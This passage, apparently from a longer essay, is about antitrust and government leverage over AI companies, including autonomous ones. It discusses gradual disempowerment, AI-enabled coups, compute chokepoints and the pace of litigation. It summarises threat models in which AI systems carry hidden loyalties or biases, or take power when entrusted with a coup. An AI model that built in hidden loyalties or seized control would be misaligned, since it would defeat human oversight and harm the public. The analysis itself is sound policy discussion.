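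A government that collected a third of its revenue from one company would be nervous about breaking it up. Voters who wanted a break-up could still elect someone who promised one, but strikes and tax revolts would no longer be effective threats.

All this assumes much more than one AI-controlled company. AI would have to replace human labor across most of the economy, and government officials would also have to rubber-stamp proposals from the AI systems they used.

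Arbel and colleagues reply that the remedy is political, because humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is formally true, but it doesn't fully answer the worry that formal powers could stop mattering. British governments, for example, still act in the king's name, though he decides very little.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these gradual scenarios leave out conflict. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it, so society drifts towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that people act on what they expect to happen. A bank can fail because enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Fear of AI could likewise produce organized resistance long before AI systems controlled much. The Kansas oil producers' campaign against Standard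 Oil supports his argument, because it took place while the company still dominated refining.

The history of the British monarchy also partly supports his view. People who are losing power usually notice and fight back, and the kings did so but still lost. They lost power through open conflict rather than quiet drift. Parliament fought a war against Charles I and executed him, and James II fled the country.

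*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an online critique, suggests that because humans can be selfish and incompetent, handing decisions to AI systems that reliably served human interests might be an improvement. It also suggests that people could perhaps deal with gradual problems as they appeared, whereas a sudden seizure of power might be obvious only when it was too late. But governments do not always act on gradual problems in time. Many of the utility holding companies, for example, had already collapsed by the time Congress acted against them.

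### Loyalty and force

A judge's order depends on people who will enforce it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove an old protection against the seizure of power, which is that leaders need many people to help them. Soldiers can refuse to fire and clerks can leak documents, but AI systems that replace them might not do either.

The three describe several routes to a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A company's executives could build hidden loyalties into systems they sell to the army. A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

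A company could escape a break-up without overthrowing the government. It could secretly build a bias in its own favor into the software that investigators used to search its documents, or use a ministry's AI assistant to find out which officials were wavering. It could also have language models write letters that were all different, for almost nothing, instead of paying for telegrams as the utility companies did in the 1930s.

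A supervised company is enough to create these dangers, because its human executives could give the orders. An autonomous company adds another. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who attempted such a coup would also make it very easy for the AI systems to take power, because he would have to trust them with the job and could not easily use other people to control them.

In 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public. The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that such models make some coups more plausible, because a smaller group could now cause targeted disruption. But a group that can disrupt a ministry's computers can't necessarily govern a country. A company that attacked its regulator would also commit a serious crime and give every other part of the government a reason to act against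 it.

As AI replaces human staff, a company also has fewer people who could blow the whistle or testify about what it has done, although its computer records may hold more than employees would have remembered.

Governments can use AI too. An antitrust agency could have a model read millions of documents or check a company's prices every minute, which would partly offset the company's larger budget. The agency should not rent that model from the company it is suing. It should also keep staff who can check the results, since it is hard to detect whether a model has been built to secretly favor someone's interests.

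### What an AI company needs from others

Governments may keep their leverage partly because AI companies depend on hardware they can't make themselves. A few factories produce nearly all advanced AI chips, and those factories rely on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centers. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments could still find and monitor enough of this hardware to restrain AI development, but he warns that they may not be able to for long.

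Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Although he was not writing about break-ups, the same chokepoints would help to enforce a court order. A government could stop a defiant company from buying new chips while its existing services kept running. The company would fall behind its competitors, and its customers would have time to move. Cutting off its electricity would work faster but hurt the public much more.

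The company also needs banks to hold its money and courts to protect its property. If it openly defied a judge, Congress could stop courts from enforcing its contracts or punishing people who copied its software. That would be very expensive for a business whose customers owe it billions of dollars.

These pressures work against all three kinds of company. They may matter most against an autonomous one, because they work even if nobody inside it obeys. They work much less well against a company that makes its own chips or owns its own power stations.

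They are also weaker against a model than against a business. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips, while running the finished model takes only a few. A government could stop a company from growing and still miss a copy of its model in a small data center. That copy could not serve hundreds of millions of customers, so the monopoly might end even if the model kept running.

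Barnett also considers which losses of control a government could undo. He thinks it could reverse the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to allow inspections. Tracking down chips that had already spread widely would be difficult, as would ending the public's dependence on AI. Reversing advances in training methods would be almost impossible. Each year, these advances cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor estimated at between 3 and 60.

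Other companies hold much of the leverage over AI developers. By May 2026 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and delivered most of OpenAI's models through its own data centers. Amazon had committed up to $8 billion to Anthropic, and Google had invested billions more. Prasad Krishnamurthy, a law professor, gives these figures in Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026). He worries that these investors could keep AI developers from threatening the investors' existing businesses.

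Microsoft could therefore seriously harm OpenAI, but doing so would damage its own investment. Google's payments gave Apple a similar reason to hold back. A government that relied on these investors would probably have to order them to act.

Competitors can sue as well. Elon Musk took OpenAI to trial over its change from a nonprofit to a business, and lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. Krishnamurthy points out that Musk owned a competing developer and would have been better off if OpenAI had stayed small. As with Standard Oil's rivals, his motive doesn't show that he was wrong, but it gave the court good reason to check his claims.

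### How close the competitors are

If another developer offers a model nearly as good, customers can leave and the government can tolerate an interruption in service. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that such an alternative will usually exist. Training a leading model is very expensive and answering one more question costs little, so AI looks at first like a natural monopoly, which is what Baxter thought the local telephone networks were.

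They reply that the market is large enough, compared with the cost of training, to have room for several companies. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train, and some people guess GPT-5 cost $1 billion. OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and may have spent around $5 billion answering users' questions.

Imitating the best AI models is also much cheaper than developing them first. Goldstein and Salib estimate that free models from companies such as DeepSeek and Meta are about six months behind the best models. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, which performed far better than GPT-4, cost just over $5 million. Critics say this figure leaves out the research that made the model possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's published methods.

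They argue that the first railway could not have kept its advantage for long if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, as they say the cost of training a given model has. Prices seem to be falling in the same way. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for its o3 model, and $1.25 for the better GPT-5.

They also doubt that the largest company will pull ahead by collecting more data from its users. Developers now improve their models mainly by giving them problems whose answers a computer can check, and rewarding the reasoning that leads to correct answers. This method depends more on well-designed problems than on millions of customers' conversations. Even if a monopoly appeared, Goldstein and Salib would leave it alone for now, because the hope of temporary profits encourages companies to innovate.

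In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) thinks the AI industry is becoming less competitive. He thinks Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft can favor their own products because they control computing power, data, models and software distribution. Corrigan took DeepSeek's success into account, so Goldstein and Salib's complaint that earlier warnings of this kind predate it doesn't apply to him. He thought DeepSeek's success showed that America should have produced such a competitor itself.

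The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Goldstein and Salib discuss only the market for models, and they concede that chips and data centers look more concentrated. A model developer could face close competitors and still depend on a rival for cloud computing, as MCI depended on Bell's local wires.

Their argument also leaves a gap on break-ups. They imagine that in 2045 four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue but keep only 1 percent as profit. None has monopoly power, because competition holds down prices. The Sherman Act's ban on monopolization would give a court no reason to divide any of them, even if an AI system ran one and that company's revenue exceeded most governments' budgets.

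A six-month lead may not stay harmless either. It matters little when it means having a model that is slightly better at writing code. But if six months' progress were enough for the leader to take over several industries, or to build a better model without human help, the followers might never catch up.

### What governments could do in late 2026

People still ran the leading AI developers in late 2026, so governments' dealings with them are evidence only about companies under human supervision. The FTC had opened inquiries into partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies, and had looked at deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired a startup's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the company. By May, it had not filed a complaint over any of these partnerships or deals, according to Bloomberg Government. In September, an FTC official confirmed to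 Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, reportedly over safety.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict a general-purpose AI model or withdraw it from the European market, and it can fine a developer that refuses. Texas had similar power over Waters-Pierce, a Standard Oil affiliate. The Commission's threat is serious as long as European sales are worth more to the developer than whatever the Commission wants it to give up.

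The American military used its power as a customer in a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep military contractors from using its products in their defense work. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

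The dispute suggests that officials were not afraid of a leading AI company, though they still depended on it. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude but gave the military six months to replace it. The government was also trying to remove the company's limits on dangerous uses. Even if governments keep their leverage over AI companies, they may not use it to make those companies safer or more competitive.

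### More competitors, less caution

Senator Bernie Sanders told Axios in October 2025 that the government should break up OpenAI (*Sanders says OpenAI should be broken up*). OpenAI replied that it competes with much larger technology companies and has grown because people find its products useful. Axios noted that no company so young had ever been broken up for being a monopoly. OpenAI was 10 years old, while Microsoft was 15 and Google 12 when they first faced antitrust investigations.

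Sanders's reasons for wanting to break up OpenAI went well beyond monopoly. He worried about lost jobs, people's attachment to AI companions, and systems that might become smarter than humans and take over. A court could not order a breakup on those grounds under the Sherman Act.

A break-up might also make his last worry worse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition puts companies that keep humans in charge at a disadvantage. Suppose one company has a manager approve every contract, which takes a day, while its competitor lets an AI system sign within a second. If customers prefer the faster company, the slower one has to copy it or shrink. Dividing a supervised monopoly could therefore produce several companies that humans supervise in name only.

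More developers could also mean more chances for an accident. If each company independently has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one of five companies causes one is nearly 10 percent. The real increase might be smaller, because each successor would have less computing power than the original company, or larger if they all began to hurry.

A monopolist can hold back a new technology without losing out to a rival, but it may do so for bad reasons. AT&T kept its answering machine secret to protect its income from calls. Corrigan also warns that if a few developers with nearly identical technology dominated the industry, their systems would share the same weaknesses. If every hospital and bank used one company's model, a single flaw could affect them all.

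Common safety rules would reduce the conflict. If every successor had to keep a human in charge of important decisions, none would lose customers to a less careful successor, though foreign competitors might still gain. Companies would find it harder to agree on such limits privately, because a promise among competitors to delay products could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. A court that divided an AI company would therefore need a regulator to set rules for all the successors, much as the Bell break-up left the FCC regulating the telephone industry.

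### Slow courts and fast models

Goldstein and Salib cite a halving of training costs every eight months, which gives a rough idea of how much could change during a lawsuit. The last column shows how much cheaper training a model of the same quality would become if costs kept falling at that rate.

| Case | Period | Length | Fall in training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Complaint to break-up order | 2 years | 8 times |
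| Google advertising | Complaint to decision on remedy | 3 years 7 months | 40 times |
| Standard Oil | Complaint to Supreme Court ruling | 4 years 6 months | 110 times |
| Google search | Complaint to decision on remedy | 4 years 10 months | 160 times |
| AT&T | Complaint to separation | 9 years 1 month | 13,000 times |

The trend might not last for nine years, so the AT&T figure is only an illustration. But even at the pace of the Google search case, a model that cost $100 million when the government sued would cost about $600,000 to reproduce by the time the judge chose a remedy, and the evidence would describe products that nobody used anymore.

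Rapid progress could end the monopoly before the court did. Google and Meta both benefited when judges considered how much their markets had changed during the litigation. An AI company could argue even more convincingly that its market had changed, and it would often be right.

The company could also gain power faster than the court could act. Hua and Belfield warn that a fine imposed several years later may not restore competition if competitors have already closed, and that the company may have earned enough by then to make the violation worthwhile. The public might also have come to depend on its systems. Directors who supervised the company's AI when the case began might only be rubber-stamping its decisions by the time the case ended.

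If the government shows early in a case that it will probably win and that waiting would cause serious harm, the judge can issue a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the final ruling. The order could forbid the company from buying a competitor or from giving its AI systems sole control of important operations. Such an order is easier to defend than a break-up because the judge can lift it later.

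AI could also shorten some of the work, since a model could search documents much faster than the lawyers in the AT&T case could. But the defendant could use the same tools to file more motions and produce more evidence. Appeals would still take time, because a small number of human judges have to read the arguments and decide.
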